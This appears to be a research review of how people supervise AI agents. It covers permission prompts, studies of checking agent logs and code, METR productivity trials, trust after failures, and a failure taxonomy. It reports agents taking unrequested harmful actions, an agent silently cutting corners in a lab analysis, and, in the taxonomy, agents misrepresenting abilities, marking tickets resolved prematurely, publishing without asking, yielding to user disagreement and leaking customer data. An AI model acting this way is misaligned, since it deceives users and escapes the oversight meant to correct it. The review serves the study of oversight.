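People probably take more care with their own files than with a vendor's test project, so the true detection rate in ordinary work may be higher. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. But it found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may also differ in their projects and habits.

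By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. With fewer prompts to refuse, refusals become rarer whether or not the agent has improved.

### Reading the record of an agent's actions

A user who skips the prompts can still check afterwards what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

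In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

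The second study compared three shorter ways to present the record: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format had its own tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty.

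Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent carried them out properly. Yet participants also struggled when they couldn't see how a piece of evidence fitted into the process. They consulted the full record most often when they had the checklist.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

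| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display therefore did not help them catch more errors. The gain came from two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display.

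With so few participants, the time saving is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this confidence. They prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's record, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still received a tick.

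The new display would look like an improvement under what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, even though its users let through as many errors as before.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's code, which gives them better evidence than a list of steps, but they still have to choose the right test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions from 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's first version was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied tests missed, and in two it failed those tests.

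Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. Participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero.

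Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly. Nearly everyone checked the work, but many checks were too general to help. Some participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

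After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They did additional checking on about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised defects more often in the second. Their confidence hardly changed. Counting checks or asking people how sure they were would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

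The researchers also recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses, and their heart and breathing data with a watch. Neither reliably indicated whether someone would catch a defect. Time on the task was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43% when they didn't), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

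A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is tentative, but it fits the idea that success reduces attention. The results also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest task.

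### Mental fatigue

Supervision can also tire people. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and identifies intensive oversight as one of its sources.

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced such fatigue. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the rate at 18% in software development, 26% in marketing and about 9% in management. Workers described mental fog, difficulty focusing and slower decisions.

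The survey asked whether people had ever felt this way, so the 14% doesn't show how often it happens. People who oversee many agents may also have heavier workloads, which would tire them with or without AI. Workers who reported the fatigue also reported more errors at work, but the survey did not test how well they checked an agent's output.

If fatigue makes checking worse, the case for running many agents at once is weaker, because the fan-out formula assumes that the fifth agent gets the same quality of attention as the first.

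### Whether users are equipped to supervise

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that agent developers are giving users a job they can't do well. The user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, judging their safety and foreseeing their effects. She has to do this with a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations that nobody designed to be easy to check. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", since over time the user practises the underlying task less and becomes worse at judging it.

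Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, training will favour confident summaries that get little scrutiny. The checklist experiment makes this more plausible, because its display raised users' confidence without helping them find more errors.

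Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, that a user can supervise an agent effectively only if she knows what it can do, can see what it is doing and can direct it. She needs all three to step in at the right time. They found that developers mostly provide ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglect knowledge and observation, so a pause button may be of little use because the user can't tell when to press it.

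In their example, a multi-agent system had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. Its agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to audit the answer.

In another case from their fieldwork, an agent in a biology laboratory compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. A user who checked only the result would have had no reason to intervene, although the same method could give a wrong answer with the next set of flies.

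Mitchell and colleagues respond to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a whole plan while it runs. In the experiment with silent defects, participants did much better in the second round, so people can learn to check more effectively. But they had first seen which of their solutions failed, and users rarely get such feedback about faults they have missed.

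The claim that supervision itself erodes skill has less support than the claim that people miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The two works are also not fully independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote both, as well as the interview study with Dhanorkar.

### Selective supervision

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic. A plan determines much of the work that follows, so it makes sense for users to review plans more carefully. Some rejections may mean that the user changed their mind, but the difference would be hard to explain if users approved everything by reflex.

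Experienced users seem to shift their attention in a similar way. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment also adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One used low-stakes results readily but wouldn't use the AI's output directly for important work. Such choices can be efficient, because a review is worthwhile only if the errors it catches would do enough harm to justify the time it takes.

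Users have to choose what to check before they know where the errors are. They respond to visible signs, such as a failed test or an implausible answer, so they can miss defects that show none. Some interviewees also said that when they were busy, they might not notice that they had stopped checking.

Knowing the subject seems to help people fix silent defects more than experience with agents does. In the experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents had no measurable effect. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a long history of delegating is not enough to show that someone's low intervention rate is justified.

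### What to report with an intervention count

An intervention count is more informative when reported with the number of errors the user found, an estimate of those she missed, and the time she spent checking. Interventions and errors found need separate counts, because users also intervene to change the requirements or take over the task.

Missed errors are the hardest to measure. One method is to have a competent person recheck a random sample of accepted work. If an auditor rechecks 50 of the clerk's 200 invoices and finds 2 remaining errors with agent A and 7 with agent B, the estimated totals for the month are 8 and 28.

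Mitchell and colleagues recommend another method, which is to plant known errors and count how many the user catches. If the clerk finds 6 of 10 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%, so her 12 corrections of real errors imply about 20 in total, of which 8 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the real errors were as easy to find as the billing defect, which had a detection rate of 75%, her 12 corrections would imply a total of 16, but if they were as hard to find as the defect that only 8% of participants fixed, the total would be 150.

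Planted errors also have side effects. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been artificially raised. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring how well people check for errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge performance. Audits disturb the user less but take up more of someone else's time.

Checking time should include periods when the user isn't typing or clicking, since some of the most careful checking may happen then. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could mean the user is paying less attention, although a better display or a more skilled user could also shorten reviews.

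These measures can reverse a comparison based on supervision alone. Suppose the clerk spends five hours a month checking agent A and four checking agent B, and each error left in the accounts later takes half an hour to correct. Agent B saves her an hour of checking, but checking and corrections together take 18 hours with B and 9 with A.

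## Time saved once supervision is counted

GDPval estimates time savings from separate averages for success rates and review times. Other researchers have timed whole jobs, including prompting, waiting and checking. The tools have changed so much since 2022 that each result applies mainly to the period when researchers collected it.

### Checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code whenever the programmer paused while typing. Each programmer worked for about 12 minutes on a set task, such as training a machine learning model. They then watched a recording of the session and labelled each moment as one of 12 activities.

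Programmers using Copilot spent 22.4% of the average session checking its suggestions, more than on any other activity. They spent 14% writing new code and 4.2% waiting for suggestions. All activities that existed only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and editing suggestions, took 51.5% of the session.

Measuring how long a suggestion stayed on screen would have missed much of the checking. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and examined it later, for instance because Copilot was supplying a function one line at a time. They spent an average of about 3 seconds checking these suggestions before accepting them, but 15 seconds in total. They edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

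The breakdown doesn't show whether Copilot saved time, because nobody worked without it. The activities specific to Copilot took about 6 of the 12 minutes, so it saved time only if it replaced more than 6 minutes of other work. Of the 21 programmers, 17 believed they had finished faster. Mozannar and colleagues cite two experiments with a comparison group, which had conflicting results. In GitHub's experiment, programmers with Copilot wrote a web server in 55.8% less time. In the other, with 24 participants, Copilot made no significant difference.

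The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Copilot was not yet an agent and 11 of the 21 participants had never used it before.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared work on real projects with and without AI. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

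Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This kept AI from seeming to raise productivity just because developers split the same work into more tasks when using it.

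Developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. They reported their working time for each, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't measure its size precisely.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but part of that gap arose because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without AI, developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

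log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

Inaccurate time reports are unlikely to explain the slowdown. For the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

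### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had. Outside experts who read a description of the trial were even more optimistic.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
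| Measured result | +19% |

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 71 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe the task would have taken 89 minutes by hand. She thinks she saved 18 minutes when she actually lost 11.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings. They mostly misjudged AI's overall effect on how long their work took.

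Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain this gap. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but others noticed no difference. Developers also did each task only once, so they had to imagine how long the alternative would have taken.

Overestimating the tools can waste time. Since developers could always work by hand, someone who judged the tools correctly should have avoided most of the loss. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved it himself. He would have stopped much earlier if he had applied the break-even rule with a realistic estimate of the next attempt's chance of success.

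### How far supervision explains the slowdown

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and kept 84 hours of usable video. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output (about 9% of their time), and waiting for it (4%). They also spent slightly more of their time idle.

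For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, these shares amount to about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. That total of about 16 minutes is close to the 19 extra minutes, before counting any prompting. But the tools also saved some time on coding and searching, so the 19 minutes are a net figure. Supervision could account for most of the slowdown, although the recordings don't prove this. Testing and debugging is a separate category in the recordings and probably includes some checking of AI-written code.

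METR's 9% can't be compared directly with the 22.4% that Mozannar and colleagues found for Copilot, because the studies measured time differently. Mozannar and colleagues asked programmers what they had been thinking about during short exercises, while METR's labellers had to judge from the screen during much longer tasks.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often rejected the others only after reading, testing or modifying the code. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

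METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two were the developers' excessive optimism and the AI's low reliability. The other three concerned the setting: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know wasn't written down. For example, one developer had to keep a particular line of code for compatibility with older versions, but the model had no access to that information.

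These causes affect different quantities in the break-even rule. A developer who knows the project well needs less time to do the task by hand, so an agent can save less time. Unwritten requirements make the task harder to specify fully and an attempt less likely to be acceptable. High standards for accepted code make review longer. The same tools might therefore save time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. One developer using Git hooks for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

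The evidence for ten other causes was unclear. For example, developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, but this could be due to chance. Developers may also have lacked practice with Cursor. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer turned out to have had over 100 hours, and he had been slower. Including him brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

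METR found evidence against the remaining six causes, such as outdated models or developers using AI when they weren't supposed to. All these findings are tentative because the study included only 16 developers.

### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

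| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By these estimates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take a returning developer about 49 minutes with it and a new recruit about 58. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR also can't track progress as precisely as the change from +19% to −18% suggests, because the first figure covers 16 developers and the second only 10 of them.

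The larger problem with the trial was which developers and tasks it left out. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased refusals.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand.

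Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, an overall saving of 20%. If she withholds those two from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI would look too short and the benefit of AI too small.

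METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also noted that refusals and withheld tasks seemed to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

Developers' belief in large savings is weak evidence by itself, given how wrong they were in the first trial. But in that trial they could tell to some extent which tasks suited AI, so the tasks they withheld in the second probably offered larger savings than those they submitted. This makes METR's conclusion plausible, though it doesn't show how large the true saving was.

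Many developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Some worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality, documentation or number of tests in the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the same amount of time didn't always produce equivalent work.

### Time that moves to code review

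METR's trials count the developer's time, including time spent on changes after review, but not the reviewer's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides evidence that this omission matters. It examines 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at other firms over the same period.

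Agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. If a developer saved an hour of coding but her colleagues spent an extra 20 minutes on review, timing only the developer would overstate the time saved.

The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results. The study is still a useful complement to METR's trials because it follows the work through the firm, beyond the person who used the agent.

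### Tasks completed without help at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
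|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate at which agents succeed without help also depends on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

A completion rate doesn't include the time researchers spend describing a task and checking the result. For a single attempt to at least break even, that time can't exceed the chance of success multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. For a three-hour task, the limit was about 41 minutes at March's completion rate and 83 minutes at October's. It would be 142 minutes with a 79% chance of success and 45 minutes with a 25% chance.

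Longer tasks can be worth delegating despite their lower success rate. At October's rate of 35%, delegating a six-hour task saves time on average if supervision takes less than 126 minutes. Whether that is enough time depends on how much longer the result takes to check than the result of a shorter task.

These limits are somewhat too strict, because they treat every task that needed help as a complete failure. An agent that needs one short correction may still save hours. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rate would rise even with the same model.

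Using agents takes money as well as human time. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $300 for each hour of an eight-hour day.

### Why time per task stops working

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, and that a growing number of its researchers use four or more agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of combined running time, including agents started by other agents. This doesn't mean that the agents did three days' worth of a person's research, since a slower agent would raise the figure without producing anything more.

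The time from starting a task to finishing it is also a poor measure of human effort. Suppose a developer gives three agents one task each, and each task would take her an hour by hand. The agents finish all three tasks in an hour, during which each task needs 15 minutes of her attention. Elapsed time per task is one hour with or without agents, so this measure shows no saving, even though she spent 45 minutes supervising work that would have taken her three hours.

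Elapsed times also overlap, so adding them up gives three hours for a period that lasted one. Dividing the hour by three gives 20 minutes per task, which is correct if she spent the remaining 15 minutes watching the agents but too high if she spent that time on something else. To find out which, a researcher has to record what she was doing as well as when each task started and finished.

Some of a supervisor's time doesn't belong to any single task, such as the minutes she loses switching between agents. Assigning those minutes to the task she turns to next is arbitrary.

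Working on several tasks at once is especially troublesome in a trial that allows AI for some tasks and prohibits it for others. A developer might work by hand on one task while an agent works on another. If she counts the whole wait as time spent on the agent's task, AI looks slower than it is. But if supervising the agent interrupts her manual task and adds ten minutes to it, manual work looks slower than it is. Running several agents can therefore bias the result in either direction, whereas tasks withheld from the trial mostly make AI look less useful.

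Researchers could instead compare people rather than tasks, with some people using AI for everything and others not at all. They could then divide each person's total working hours by the amount of acceptable work, without assigning every minute to a task. METR listed this option in its February update, but expected even more developers to refuse and the results to be less precise. The amount of work is also hard to compare when people choose their own tasks, since an agent can produce more code without accomplishing more.

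### Counting active human hours

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task and counting only active human time. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

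Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. That is 45% less human time, or a speedup of 1.8 times.

The design avoids several problems in the earlier trial. Participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI, and nobody had to work without it. An agent's running time doesn't count as human work while the participant is doing something else. Active hours include time spent supervising, so a model that needed more correction would use up more of the participant's allowance.

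The result comes from a single task that is unusually easy to check, because a participant can run the script and see whether it has become faster. On work without such a clear measure, reviewing would probably take a larger share of the time, and a better model might save less time overall.

The pilot also compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand. If people using Opus 4.6 needed as much time as people without AI, those using Fable 5 would need 55% of the manual time. If Opus 4.6 had already halved the manual time, they would need about 28%.

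## How failures change trust

A failed attempt wastes time and may also lead the user to check the next result more closely, do some tasks herself, or stop using the agent.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the user's belief that the agent will do the task as intended. Reliance is the user's behavior, such as delegating work or accepting results without fully checking them. The two can differ. A developer with a deadline may accept code she doubts, and one whose employer requires code review may read every line written by an agent she trusts.

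In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call Lee and See's (2004) account of trust in automation foundational. In that account, trust depends on how people perceive a system's performance, process and purpose, which are roughly how well it works, how it works and what it is for. A failure can damage one of these perceptions more than the others. A user has reason to doubt an agent's performance if it adds up a bill wrongly, and its process if it gets the total right but reads private files it didn't need.

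Trust calibration is how closely trust matches the agent's actual reliability on a task. Suppose a developer believes that 2% of an agent's database changes contain a fault, when the true rate is 20%. A missed fault wastes five hours, and a 15-minute review would catch 60% of faults. By her estimate, a review saves only 3.6 minutes on average, so she skips it. One of the changes then corrupts a table of customer orders. After looking back at earlier changes, she raises her estimate to 15%. At that rate a review would save 27 minutes on average, so she starts checking. Her estimate is still too low, but reviewing is worthwhile at the true rate too, since it saves an average of 36 minutes.

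Her trust has fallen, and she is better off because it now more closely matches the agent's reliability. If she also stopped delegating small text edits, which the agent almost always gets right, her trust in it for those tasks would be too low and she would lose time. Whether a fall in trust is good therefore depends on how reliable the agent is at the task.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on trust after errors used statistical forecasting models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done from their application data, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Each participant first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate a person's were, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine a cash bonus.

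| Forecast and choice | Participants | Fall in confidence in the model after seeing it perform (1–5 scale) | Correlation between seeing both perform and rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or oneself | 361 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Airline passengers, model or oneself | 410 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Airline passengers, repeated with more people | 1,036 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Students, model or another person | 354 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

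The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and test statistics. The correlations compare people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model perform. They range from small to moderate, so seeing the model make mistakes made people less willing to use it but didn't deter everyone.

The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of those who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet as a group they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. In the smaller airline study, this difference is no longer significant if the comparison includes only those who saw the model do better.

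Seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in that person's forecasts in only one of the four studies. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, though worse at avoiding obvious ones. Users would often be right to think that an AI agent learns less from its mistakes than a person does, because corrections may not carry over to the next session.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and points to the widespread use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. This is compatible with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasters. The preference disappeared once they saw its mistakes.

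People are more willing to use an imperfect model when they can change its output. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people learned that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they couldn't alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Allowing smaller adjustments had almost the same effect in another experiment, where 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% chose one they could adjust by up to 10.

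Another experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this lasted after they saw results. Everyone made ten forecasts with the model and then learned their average error. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who could not adjust the forecasts. For the next round, 30% of those who could adjust them chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of the others.

Users of AI agents can usually edit the work or ask for changes, so they may tolerate errors better than the participants in the 2015 experiments. But adjusting a forecast means changing one number, whereas correcting an agent's work can take longer than doing the task by hand. If having some control makes people less sensitive to bad results, it may also keep them relying on an agent that performs poorly.

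### Confidently wrong answers and repeated failures

These experiments don't show how trust changes as failures accumulate. In the 2015 studies, participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all at least slightly wrong, and then made a single choice. In the last experiment from 2016, participants received one average score before choosing again. The researchers did not vary the number of errors in either case or follow participants to see whether trust recovered.

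*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how a run of confident wrong answers affects users' trust. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were right. The system was normally right 70% of the time, and was more confident when it was right. After the tenth question, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of 70% or more. The system then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

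This group went on to bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who had seen no such failures. They also judged the answers correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. Correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets less, though they also lowered people's earnings. A second experiment changed the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Total earnings after the failures |
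|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single failure had no statistically clear effect on bets. More failures lowered bets further, but only up to about five, and bets had barely recovered by the end. Earnings kept falling as failures increased, partly because people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After nine failures, they judged only 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% later.

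The system was as reliable after the failures as before, so the lower trust cost participants money. But they couldn't know that its reliability had recovered, so some caution was reasonable. The bets also measure trust only indirectly. Participants could bet that an answer was wrong, so a bet shows how sure they were of their own judgment about the system. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether the loss of trust lasts for days or weeks.

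Failures may have a shorter effect on how carefully people check an agent's work than on how much they trust it. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct result. A user could therefore remain wary of an agent and still go back to checking its work superficially.

### The MANDATE taxonomy

An agent can fail in more ways than a forecasting model because it also chooses actions and reports on them. Mittal and colleagues looked for such failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They were studying how an agent carried out its task, so they excluded cases where it failed only because it lacked the ability.

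The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and built a first list of categories from these. They then used a language model to search larger samples for anything missing, which added six categories. The result, called MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Categories | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Denies being able to send email although it has a mail connection |
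| Autonomy boundary failure | 6 | 15.7% | Publishes code changes without asking |
| Social norm violation | 4 | 6.8% | Abandons a sound analysis because the user disagrees |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm it |
| Adherence failure | 4 | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Termination and resource failure | 3 | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
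| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Reveals other customers' names and reservations |

The shares come from 6,623 failures that a language model found and labelled in 4,367 posts. In a check of 95 posts, its labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

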